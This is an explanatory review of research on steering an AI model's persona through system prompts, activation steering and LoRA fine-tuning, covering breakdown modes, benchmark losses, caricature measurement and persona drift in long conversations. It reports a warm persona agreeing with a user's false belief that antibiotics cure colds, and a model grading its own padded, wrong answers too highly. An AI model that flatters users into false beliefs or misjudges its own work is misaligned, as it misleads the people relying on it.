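# How Far an AI Assistant's Persona Can Be Steered Before Coherence and Quality Break Down

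## The default persona, three ways to steer it, and how breakdown is measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. A model's persona is the character its answers express (its traits, tone, values and claimed identity). Its default persona, the one it uses when nobody asks for another, stays much the same from day to day. It is polite, informative, ready to help and open about being an AI.

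People may want an AI assistant to adopt a persona other than its default. A game studio may want a pirate, for example, and a teacher may want Socrates. Any deliberate change of persona counts as steering. A model steered too far toward the pirate may answer every question with "arr", drop the persona, make arithmetic errors or stop producing English. How far it can be steered before it breaks down depends on the steering method and on which failures count as breakdown.

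### Where the default persona comes from

Developers build an assistant in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting text well requires other abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like the procedure for multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. A base model can therefore write as a great many characters, most of whom are not helpful assistants.

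A base model can already act as an assistant. Developers format a document as a dialogue, put the user's question in the user's turn, and have the model write the turn of a character labelled "Assistant". Marks and colleagues describe an early method that puts fourteen sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the dialogue, so that another helpful answer becomes the most likely continuation.

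In the second phase, post-training, developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful or mistaken ones less likely. After enough post-training, the model acts as the helpful assistant without any sample conversations.

It is less clear what happens to the model's other characters. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes post-training as selecting one character from many and making it the main one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead describes post-training as assembling the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, along with the values in those fragments. Both accounts are hypotheses, but under either one the material for other characters is still in the weights, which would explain why a few lines of instruction can make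 the model play a pirate.

A persona is also different from the model that produces it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares the assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss without believing he exists. The distinction matters for breakdown because steering can damage either the persona or the model itself, and the symptoms differ.

### Steering with a system prompt

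A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. A developer might write "You are a humorous assistant", and the model then predicts the assistant's next turn from that text and the conversation so far. The system prompt affects the model's output only as part of this input and doesn't change its weights.

Steering harder with a prompt means writing a stronger instruction. "Add a witty tone" is mild. One of the humour prompts in *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) is stronger: "Respond as if you're a stand-up comedian trying to get laughs". But prompts have no natural unit of strength. The closest thing to a scale is a graded series, such as the one in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), where the system prompts range from discouraging a trait to encouraging it.

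### Activation steering

Activation steering has an adjustable strength. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers attached to it, called activations, and in a large model this list has thousands of numbers. Activation steering changes the activations while the model is writing, without changing the prompt or the weights. It usually does this by adding a steering vector, a list of the same length that represents a trait or character.

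To find that vector, researchers most often take a difference in means. The recipe that Izawa and colleagues follow goes like this:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and its partner asks for the opposite. For humour, one partner reads "Keep your responses straightforward and serious."
2. Put the same 20 questions to the model under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers.
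3. At one chosen layer, record the activations for each answer and average them over the answer's tokens.
4. Average the 100 answers with the trait, average the 100 without it, and subtract.

In symbols, with T for the target answers and N for the neutral ones:

v = mean of h over T − mean of h over N

What the two groups share (the questions, the language, the grammar) should roughly cancel, leaving what distinguishes them. If the funny answers are also longer or have more exclamation marks, v will partly reflect those differences too, along with the humour.

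To steer, one adds the vector to the model's activations as it answers a new question:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, h' is the altered list, and the steering coefficient α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from the trait. Izawa and colleagues make the addition at every token of the answer.

This invented example shows the arithmetic with three numbers per token, though a real model has thousands. Suppose two funny answers have average activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, −1, 2), and two serious ones have (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The means are (4, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, −2, 1). A new question then produces h = (2, 1, 0).

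| α | h' = h + αv |
|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3, −1) |
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 1 | (5, −1, 1) |
| 5 | (17, −9, 5) |

At α = 1 the new activations look much like those of the funny answers. At α = 5 the first number is 17, and nothing in the original sample went above 5.

The size of the push is α times the length of v, so the coefficient alone doesn't measure it. Here v has length √14, or about 3.7, so a team that scales its vectors to length 1 would need α = 3.7 to match α = 1 here. The same coefficient may therefore produce quite different pushes in two experiments, even with the same model and layer.

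### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. To give a model a new persona, developers collect answers in the desired character, or pairs of answers in which one suits the character better, and train the model until it produces such answers on its own. This is called character training when the aim is to change the default persona rather than to teach a role the model plays on request. *Open Character Training* (2025) starts with a hand-written description of the character, then trains the model on preference pairs, and then on text in which the model reflects on itself.

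Retraining every weight in a large model is expensive, and many studies use a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A layer's weights form grids of numbers. Call one such grid W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ untouched and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. For an input x, the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

The saving comes from B and A being thin. Hu and colleagues give 12,288 as the width of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. A square grid of that width holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 98,304. Training starts with B at zero, so the add-on initially leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

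Like h' = h + αv, the LoRA formula adds a term to what the layer would have computed. αv is the same at every token, but BAx depends on the input x, so training can give it a strong effect on some inputs and almost none on others. Fine-tuning has no single setting equivalent to α. Its strength depends on the number of examples, the number of training passes over them, and the size of each training step.

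### Five ways for a steered model to go wrong

"Breakdown" covers several faults that need not come together.

Caricature is a fault in how a model portrays a persona. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) sets two conditions for it. A reader must be able to tell the answer from a generic one, and the answer must exaggerate the persona's distinguishing features at the expense of the topic. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about computers as "a person" but about identity as a nonbinary person. A distinctive answer isn't necessarily a caricature, since people with different lives do hold different opinions on some subjects.

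A persona is inconsistent when it contradicts itself, as when a model playing a lifelong vegetarian recommends its favourite steakhouse three answers later. A change of tone does not count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* judges consistency by values: someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one person, because persona and situation together predict what they will do. A grader therefore has to decide whether the situation changed, which makes inconsistency harder to detect.

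Incoherence is a failure of the text, in which the answer rambles, loses track of the question or stops forming meaningful sentences. In one sample from Izawa and colleagues, a reply to a question about household recycling degenerates into repeating the word "like".

Capability loss is lower performance on tasks that the unsteered model could do. Suppose a question says that Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and asks how many each person gets. The unsteered model answers 6, while the steered model writes just as clearly but answers 8. One mistake proves little, so the term applies when the error rate rises over many such questions.

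The remaining fault is loss of reliability in a model that is still fluent. Suppose a user writes that they feel dreadful and are sure antibiotics will cure their cold, and a very warm persona agrees. When asked neutrally, the same model answers that antibiotics do not work on viruses, so the knowledge is still there. The boundary with capability loss is blurry, and the practical way to find it is to ask the same question with and without the emotional framing. For users, this may well be the worst of the five faults, because nothing about the wrong answer looks broken and they might act on it.

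### What the scores measure

Most studies of persona steering report two scores from an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. The trait score, usually from 0 to 100, rates how strongly an answer shows the intended trait. The coherence score, usually on the same scale, rates how clear and consistent the answer is. Izawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with a separate grading prompt for each score. They averaged the scores the judge could have given, weighting each by its probability, instead of using only the one it wrote. For example, if the judge assigned a 60 percent probability to 80 and a 40 percent probability to 70, the score would be 76.

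A trait score does not separate a strong portrayal from a caricature. Both can earn 95. Cheng and colleagues built a separate measure of exaggeration for that purpose. They generate text about the topic with no particular persona, and text from the persona with no particular topic, and find the words that distinguish the two sets. Those words define an axis running from "all topic" to "all persona". The answer's position on it, rescaled, is

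exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

where each s is the average similarity of a set of texts to the persona end. With invented values of −0.1 for topic-only text, 0.3 for persona-only text and 0.2 for the answers under test, the result is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Those answers would lie three quarters of the way to text with no topic at all.

Coherence scores also need careful reading, because a high score is weak evidence that a model is still reliable. In the grading prompt that Izawa and colleagues used, 0 means text that is not even valid English, and 50 means rambling that half makes sense. A score of 100 requires a clear grasp of the question and no hallucinations (invented facts). But the judge must also disregard correctness, so a completely wrong answer can still score 100. The prompt leaves it unclear whether a confidently invented date is a hallucination or just an incorrect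 answer.

Izawa and colleagues also checked the judge against people. Three annotators each picked the more coherent answer in 60 pairs, and they agreed with the judge 91.7 percent of the time. But every pair matched an answer scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30, so the check supports the judge only on large gaps. It doesn't establish whether a fall from 90 to 80 reflects a real loss of coherence.

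Perplexity needs no judge. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Lower values mean more predictable text, and a text whose every token had probability 1/10 has perplexity 10. Steering studies usually compute the perplexity of the steered model's answer under the unsteered model. This can mislead in both directions. Good pirate dialect raises perplexity because the unsteered model gives its wording low probability. An answer that has broken down into repeating "like" can have low perplexity, because after forty repetitions the next one is easy to predict.

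Researchers measure capability loss by giving the same model standard exams before and after steering. These tests are old and no longer very informative about the best current models, but they are still useful for this comparison.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 percent. In the paper's scoring, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability, so the score does not measure whether the model can still write a paragraph.

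*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, including the one about Beth's cookies. The model has to write out its reasoning, and an early mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, so GSM8K should be more sensitive to disturbed writing than a multiple-choice test. Errors in the dataset add some noise to the scores. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2 percent of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the samples printed in the paper seems to be among them. The guests at Tina's party drink 22 of her 36 sodas, but the official solution counts 25 and reports 11 left over instead of 14.

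IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes about 500 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Program checks have an advantage over an LLM judge. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) compared the two on similar tasks and warns that the judge's inflated scores hide part of the decline in performance. But IFEval is narrow. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models overfit to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks and do worse on new ones. A nonsensical response can also pass the length check if it is long enough.

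### Four questions in the word "stable"

Whether the default persona is "stable" sounds like one question, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

One question is how small a push changes the persona. If a single sentence in a system prompt produces a convincing pirate, the default is easy to leave. Steering methods are hard to compare on this point because a sentence, a steering coefficient and a thousand training examples have no common unit. They can be compared at equal trait scores, or by the model's position on the Assistant Axis, a direction in activation space that Anthropic uses to measure how close a model is to its default persona.

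Another question is how far the persona can be pushed before quality fails. The answer is a range that depends on which of the five faults one measures. It is also independent of how easily the persona shifts. A model might take up any role when asked and play it well for hours, or it might resist every mild push and then break down under a strong one.

Reversion is the return of the default persona, either after steering ends or while it is still applied. Deleting a system prompt or setting α to zero ends the steering, but the answers already given in character stay in the conversation and still influence the model. With LoRA, subtracting BA recovers the original weights, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the return is certain and isn't evidence about the persona. A fine-tuned model is better tested by leaving the new weights in place and checking whether the old assistant resurfaces in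 long or unusual conversations. Reversion during steering can be gradual, as when a model prompted to act as a pirate slowly stops doing so. The default persona can also change over a conversation without any steering, which is called persona drift.

The last question is whether training can replace the default, so that the new character appears without being asked for. The answer could be yes under almost any answers to the other three questions. Post-training gave a base model with many characters one default, and more training might create another that is just as hard to dislodge. It might also only teach the model a role, with the old assistant still underneath. A few friendly test questions would not distinguish these outcomes, because the model would answer in the new character either way.

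## Prompt experiments: what assigning a role does to accuracy and portrayal

The simplest way to test a persona is to give a model the same questions with and without a role in the prompt, and compare the answers. Many of these experiments use professions rather than pirates, because people often write "You are an expert economist" in the hope of a better answer about economics. (Prompts that ask for warmth raise a separate problem, which comes up with the fine-tuning experiments.)

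### Exam scores under expert personas

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion weights. Eight personas were experts, such as a mathematician or a software engineer, and four were defined by how they behave, such as a safety monitor. Each persona had prompts of three lengths, from a bare label ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150 tokens.

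Expert personas of every length lowered the score on MMLU. In the main comparison, the model got 71.6 percent right without a persona, 68.0 percent with the bare label and 66.3 percent with the long description.

The study also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, with an LLM judge grading the answers from 1 to 10. For three collections of harmful requests, it counted refusals. This table compares five of the models with and without the persona matched to each task.

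| Model | MMLU (%) | Coding (1–10) | Humanities (1–10) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.40 → 6.75 | 8.40 → 7.55 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 9.00 → 7.35 | 8.65 → 8.00 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 8.30 → 7.15 | 8.18 → 7.85 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 5.70 → 6.30 | 6.65 → 7.35 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 5.10 → 6.55 | 7.22 → 6.75 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

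The MMLU column is the strongest evidence here. All five models lost accuracy, and on a test of 14,042 questions even Mistral's small drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The MT-Bench scores are weaker evidence, since each category has only ten questions. For Qwen's coding score, the margins of error (0.58 without the persona and 1.0 with it) are about as large as the drop. The two R1 models, which were trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, got better at coding under every persona, including irrelevant ones. Writing scores fell in four of the five models, and Mistral did worse in all eight categories, although Hu and colleagues conclude that personas damage recall but improve style, tone and format.

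Refusals rose in the three models that already refused some requests. On one collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the long safety-monitor prompt raised refusals from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. But the tests contained no harmless requests, so they didn't measure whether the persona also made the models refuse too much.

Most of Llama's 22-point fall on MMLU comes from social science, where its score dropped from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The study had no social-science expert persona, so the researchers used a long description of a "helpful assistant" instead. With the same description, Llama's score fell only six points on the miscellaneous subjects. A habit of favouring one answer letter might explain the below-chance score, which forgetting alone would not. Llama also lost 4.4 points when the researchers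 deleted its default system prompt without adding a persona, so part of the drop may come from losing that prompt.

Hu and colleagues then built PRISM to keep the gains and avoid the losses. The model writes practice questions, answers each one with and without a persona, and picks the better answer. The persona answers it picks become training data for a LoRA add-on, and a small gate learns which questions to send through the add-on. On Qwen, the gate sent about 6 percent of MMLU questions and 73 to 78 percent of the safety prompts through it, and the MMLU score stayed at 71.7.

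An early version of PRISM had the model grade answers one at a time. Mistral preferred the answers it wrote as a mathematician in 68 percent of cases, but an outside judge scored that persona almost three points lower in maths. Mistral had been giving higher marks to longer working, even when the result was wrong.

### More depth, less clarity

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, graded six qualities separately because a single overall grade can hide changes that cancel out. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 1,140 open-ended questions under four conditions: no role, a one-line generic expert, and two conditions in which software picked one of 38 specialist role prompts to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

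The overall average hardly changed, from 4.390 with no role to 4.382 with the better of the two selection methods. But depth of expertise rose from 3.638 to 3.923, while clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550. Accuracy barely changed (4.054 to 4.005). The generic one-line expert prompt also raised depth and lowered clarity, but by less than the fuller role prompts. Answers with a specialist role were also longer, with more caveats, more jargon and more structured recommendations.

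Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the question. On advice questions, the specialist roles scored slightly higher than no role (4.403 against 4.376). Someone who has had chest pain for three days, for example, may want the caveats. Answers given without a role scored higher on questions such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation (4.435 against 4.319), where the person asking mostly wants a clear explanation.

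The differences are small and come from one answering model and one judge. LLM judges also tend to favour long, professional-sounding answers, which makes the gain in depth harder to trust. The loss of clarity is more convincing because it goes against that bias.

### Does a role interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest that the exam scores fell because a persona prompt puts the model into an instruction-following mode, learned in post-training, that interferes with recall of facts learned in pre-training. Consistent with this, longer personas lowered MMLU scores more, and the models most heavily trained to follow system prompts generally lost the most. But both findings would also fit the simpler explanation that any long, unfamiliar text before the question impairs a small model's performance.

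If assigning a role were itself what lowered performance, the kind of role shouldn't matter much. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Principled Personas* by running nine open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 27 knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tasks. Each persona had one attribute, such as expertise in the task's subject, a name or a favourite colour.

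Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Irrelevant details did more harm, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case, even though a line such as "Your favorite color is green" is unlikely to interfere with recall more than "You are an expert in math". The measure is harsh because it takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours, but a regression across all models and tasks also found that names and colours lowered accuracy on average, while narrowly specialised experts raised it.

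Different scoring methods may explain some of the disagreement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues let the models write out their answers, while Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. A persona could change those probabilities without removing the model's knowledge.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model first answered without a persona, then revised that answer in character, so any fact it had recalled was already in the draft. This helped the two largest models withstand irrelevant details, but the remedies as a group made the smaller models less accurate. In those models, at least, some of the damage probably happens after recall, when the model rewrites a correct answer.

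*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) proposes instead that a role helps only when the model has an accurate idea of the persona and its field. The study gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, increasingly detailed descriptions of the persona in exam subjects where role-playing had helped little. The added detail only partly made up for gaps in the model's knowledge. This account would explain why an expert role helps only in some subjects, but not why a favourite colour lowers a maths score.

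### Results on newer models

The models in these studies are small or old by late 2026. But Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took real requests from public chat logs and wrote two versions of each, one with a role and one without. One request asked for code to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, and its two versions differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". Both versions of each request included constraints that a program could check, such as a length of exactly eight sentences.

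The role made most models' answers more expert. In the sepsis example, the answer without a role was a generic prediction pipeline, while the answer with the data scientist role included a warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. Expert depth, measured on a scale converted to percentage points, rose by 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash but didn't change for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

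With a role assigned, the share of prompts whose constraints the model fully met fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4, 29 for Gemini 3 Flash and 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. A program checked the constraints, so an LLM judge's taste can't explain the drop, and adjusting for answer length made almost no difference. The models mostly broke rules about what the text should contain, and did better on rules about its outer format. Each request ran for three to five turns with a simulated user, so later turns may reflect how the conversations with and without the role diverged, as well as the role itself.

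This result is hard to reconcile with the recall explanation. If a persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode, the model should follow more instructions, but all eight models followed fewer. Hu and colleagues did report better format-following, but they relied on an LLM judge. Perhaps a role implies its own standard for a good answer, which can conflict with the prompt's other instructions. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a cardiologist has to write a clinical guideline without commas, which real guidelines use heavily. This conjecture would explain the broken constraints and might also explain some of the lost exam marks.

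There is less evidence on whether newer models lose factual accuracy when given a role. Ji and colleagues had an LLM judge score the correctness of the answers, but whether accuracy rose or fell depended on which judge they used. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used questions with known answers and ten personas, and found differences of at most 0.8 points in frontier models. Results for other models were mixed: GPT-4o mini gained 1.6 points, one model that had scored 93.2 percent lost five or six points under every persona, and GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5 points, though it also returned many empty answers. A role therefore seems to add or remove little knowledge in the strongest models.

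### How CoMPosT measures caricature

A model can keep all its knowledge and still portray someone badly. CoMPosT, a 2023 method for detecting caricature, appeared after researchers had begun using language models in place of survey respondents. It separately scores two conditions for caricature, individuation (whether the text is distinctive) and exaggeration (whether the persona crowds out the topic).

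The study paired personas with topics, such as "nonbinary person" with "How to Dress For a Funeral". For each pair, GPT-4 wrote 100 forum comments from each of three prompts: one with both the persona and the topic, one with the topic but only "a person" as the author, and one with the persona but no topic.

For individuation, a classifier (a program that learns to sort items into groups) trains on 160 of the 200 comments about funerals, then guesses which of the remaining 40 came from the persona prompt. For example, if it got 38 right, the score would be 38/40 = 0.95. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

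Exaggeration is a position on the axis from topic to persona. For this pair, the persona words include "gender", "identity" and "society", and the topic words include "funeral", "deceased" and "dark". An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then processes the sentences containing each word. The axis between the two groups is

V = mean of the persona words − mean of the topic words

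Suppose each list had only two numbers, with means of (0.9, 0.2) for the persona words and (0.1, 0.8) for the topic words. Then V = (0.8, −0.6). A comment's position on this axis is its cosine similarity to V, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. When both lists have length 1, as they do here, the cosine similarity is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

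| Invented comment | Embedding | Similarity to V |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.352 |
| Persona only | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.600 |
| Persona and topic | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.280 |

The exaggeration formula then gives

exaggeration = (0.280 + 0.352) / (0.600 + 0.352) ≈ 0.66

In this made-up case, the comment about funeral clothes is about two thirds of the way to being only about gender identity. GPT-4's real comments could be just as one-sided. When it wrote as a nonbinary person about reading guitar music, it wrote mostly about self-expression and acceptance and hardly mentioned notation.

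In the forum setting, Cheng and colleagues found the most exaggeration in nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The broad topic "health" also produced more caricature than a specific question about whether social media harms mental health.

The method can miss stereotypes, though. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without an assigned topic, it sometimes praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona got a low exaggeration score. A low score means only that the comments stayed on topic.

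### Polarized personas in a simulated network

Caricature may matter more when many personas interact, because each one reacts to the others. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built a simulated Twitter in which 500 personas read posts, reposted them and decided whom to follow. They based each persona on a respondent to a 2020 survey of American voters and rewrote that person's answers as instructions such as "You are a strong Democrat".

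The researchers removed political statements from the personas in three steps: first the lists of people and groups a persona loved or hated, then its party, and then its 2020 vote. The personas kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", along with their demographics and the issues they cared about.

Before the simulation, each persona filled in a questionnaire with every question in a separate prompt, which makes this part a single-turn experiment. With the full description, the gap between a persona's warmth toward its own party and toward the other was about 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing the love and hate lists brought the gap back to the survey's value. But every Democratic persona still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona described Democrats the same way. Those judgments softened only when the party label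 was also removed.

The network followed a similar pattern. The study measured segregation with the E-I index:

E-I = (links between parties − links within parties) / all links

The index runs from −1, when nobody follows anyone from the other party, to 1. Among US state legislators on Twitter, 21.5 percent of links cross party lines, or an index of about −0.57. With full personas, the simulated network was close to −1. Removing the love and hate lists and the party label from the personas raised the index the most, and removing the vote as well brought cross-party links close to the legislators' level. Removing the same statements from the public profiles, which the other personas could read, had little effect. The main results come from GPT-4o mini and held in three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

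Some of this exaggeration came from the prompts themselves. The survey asked people to rate parties and public figures from 0 to 100, and the researchers, following earlier work, turned any rating of 10 or below into "You hate" and any rating of 90 or above into "You love". They also suggest a broader cause. A survey records where people stand on each question but often not how much they care, and a prompt turns every answer into an instruction that always applies. As a result, a persona based on someone who rarely thinks about politics considers it before every click.

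No version of the personas matched all the real-world data. When Democratic personas followed members of the other party at close to the real rate, the personas' feelings toward the two parties were milder than those in the survey. A simulation that reproduces one real statistic may therefore be wrong about others.

### Whether more detail would help

One could object that these personas are thin, and that a fuller description would produce a more realistic person. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*. They generated profiles from census statistics, had a language model fill in life histories and interests, and gave each persona a standard personality questionnaire. They also used profiles of fictional characters. They report that as profiles become more detailed and realistic, the personas' answers become more stable and easier to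 tell apart, and the way traits change with age comes closer to human data.

That evidence supports a narrower claim than the reply depends on. Stable and distinctive answers can still be caricatures, and being easy to tell apart is the first of CoMPosT's two conditions for caricature. A persona that gives the most extreme answer to every question would be very stable. The comparison with human age curves is better evidence, but it uses population averages, which can look right even when the individuals behind them are stereotypes. The longer profiles were also more realistic, so the improvement is hard to attribute to length alone. Bai and colleagues deliberately avoided stricter tests of validity, arguing that they would miss gradual progress. That is reasonable for tracking improvement, but it leaves open whether the personas are accurate.

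In the polarization study, by contrast, the portrayal improved when the researchers removed detail. They also added a line to each persona, "You love soccer" for half and "You hate soccer" for the other half, and political segregation stayed the same. One sentence about soccer is much less detail than a life history, so this doesn't refute Bai and colleagues, but it suggests that which details a prompt includes matters more than how many. Michailidis and colleagues propose building personas from interviews, where people talk mostly about what matters to them.

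The wording of a persona prompt can also affect the results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 attributes, such as age or attitude to risk, shifted the answers of small open models. In all six models they tested with reworded prompts, patterns learned under the old wording predicted the new answers less well than patterns learned under the new wording. An experiment with a single persona template may therefore have measured the effect of the template as much as that of the persona.

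A poor portrayal may reflect a sparse prompt rather than a limit of the model. The prompt "a nonbinary person" gives the model one fact to build a whole comment around. Cheng and colleagues point out that people also produce stereotypes from such prompts. To attribute the caricature to the model, a study would need to show that it persists across different wordings and when the description includes enough relevant information. Ideally, the study would also compare the model's output with what human writers produce from the same prompts.

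## Long conversations: whether an assigned persona lasts

Many uses require a persona to last for a whole conversation. For example, a tutor assigned to teach by the Socratic method is no longer doing so if it starts giving away answers halfway through a lesson, even if they are all correct. Researchers need conversations of many turns to find out whether a persona lasts and what replaces it if it doesn't.

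### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One copy might be told to always reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how likely the text is to be French.

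Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less and less as each conversation went on. It also gradually took on its partner's instruction, so a model told to speak French might start gushing too if its partner had been told to gush.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its system prompt was declining. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that sets how much that token influences the new one. The weights add up to 1, so in a longer conversation each token gets less on average. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10 percent of it once the text reached 1,000 tokens and 2 percent at 5,000.

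The actual decline was less smooth. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly constant within each reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the language model's own words stay within the range of activations set by the prompt, while the conversation partner's words widen it.

They then tried to reverse the decline with split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention, π, to a power k between 0 and 1. With π = 0.09 and k = 0.5, the share rises to 0.3, and the shares of all other tokens shrink to keep the total at 1. The model followed its instructions better but lost some MMLU accuracy. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, and worked better than split-softmax in the later rounds.

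Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that falling attention accompanies drift, not that it causes it. Extra attention might also strengthen an instruction that had faded for some other reason.

### Sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports a much longer test on three commercial models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One system prompt specified a sarcastic consultant who mocks the user but still gives sound advice. Another specified a cold, formal, machine-like consultant with no empathy.

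DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages and no replies. A quarter dealt with entertainment, and the rest with finance, medicine or mental health. Every model answered every script three times (as the sarcastic persona, as the cold one and with no persona), producing 90,000 replies in total. DeepSeek-V3 also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathic language and human-likeness, using sample ratings from five people as a guide.

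Both personas worked at first. In the first 33 turns, the sarcastic prompt raised inappropriate communication by 3.4 to 4.6 points over the same model's default, and the cold prompt lowered empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points.

To follow the personas after that, Reani and colleagues measured their distance from the default:

D = |Y_persona − Y_default|

The two Y values are ratings of the same model's replies to the same message in the same script, with and without the persona. If a sarcastic reply gets 6 for inappropriate communication and the default reply gets 1, the distance is 5. The researchers averaged D over the three unpleasant qualities for the sarcastic persona, and over empathy and human-likeness for the cold persona. They then fitted a straight line to see how D changed from turn 1 to turn 100.

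| Persona | Model | Early distance | Late distance | Fitted change over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | −2.47 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | −2.56 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | −0.23 |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | −1.15 |
| Cold | GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.73 |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | −0.69 |

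All six distances shrank, but by very different amounts. Two models lost most of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold persona warmed up in every model but was still far from the default at the end.

The two personas moved in opposite directions, each toward the default: the sarcastic one became more pleasant and the cold one more emotional. A fall in sarcasm alone would not show that a model was returning to its default, because calmer scripts could also cause it. But calmer scripts would have changed the default replies too, and the comparison allows for that. If the replies had instead become erratic at random, they would have landed above the default on some turns and below it on others. Because D ignores the sign, those differences would add up instead of cancelling out.

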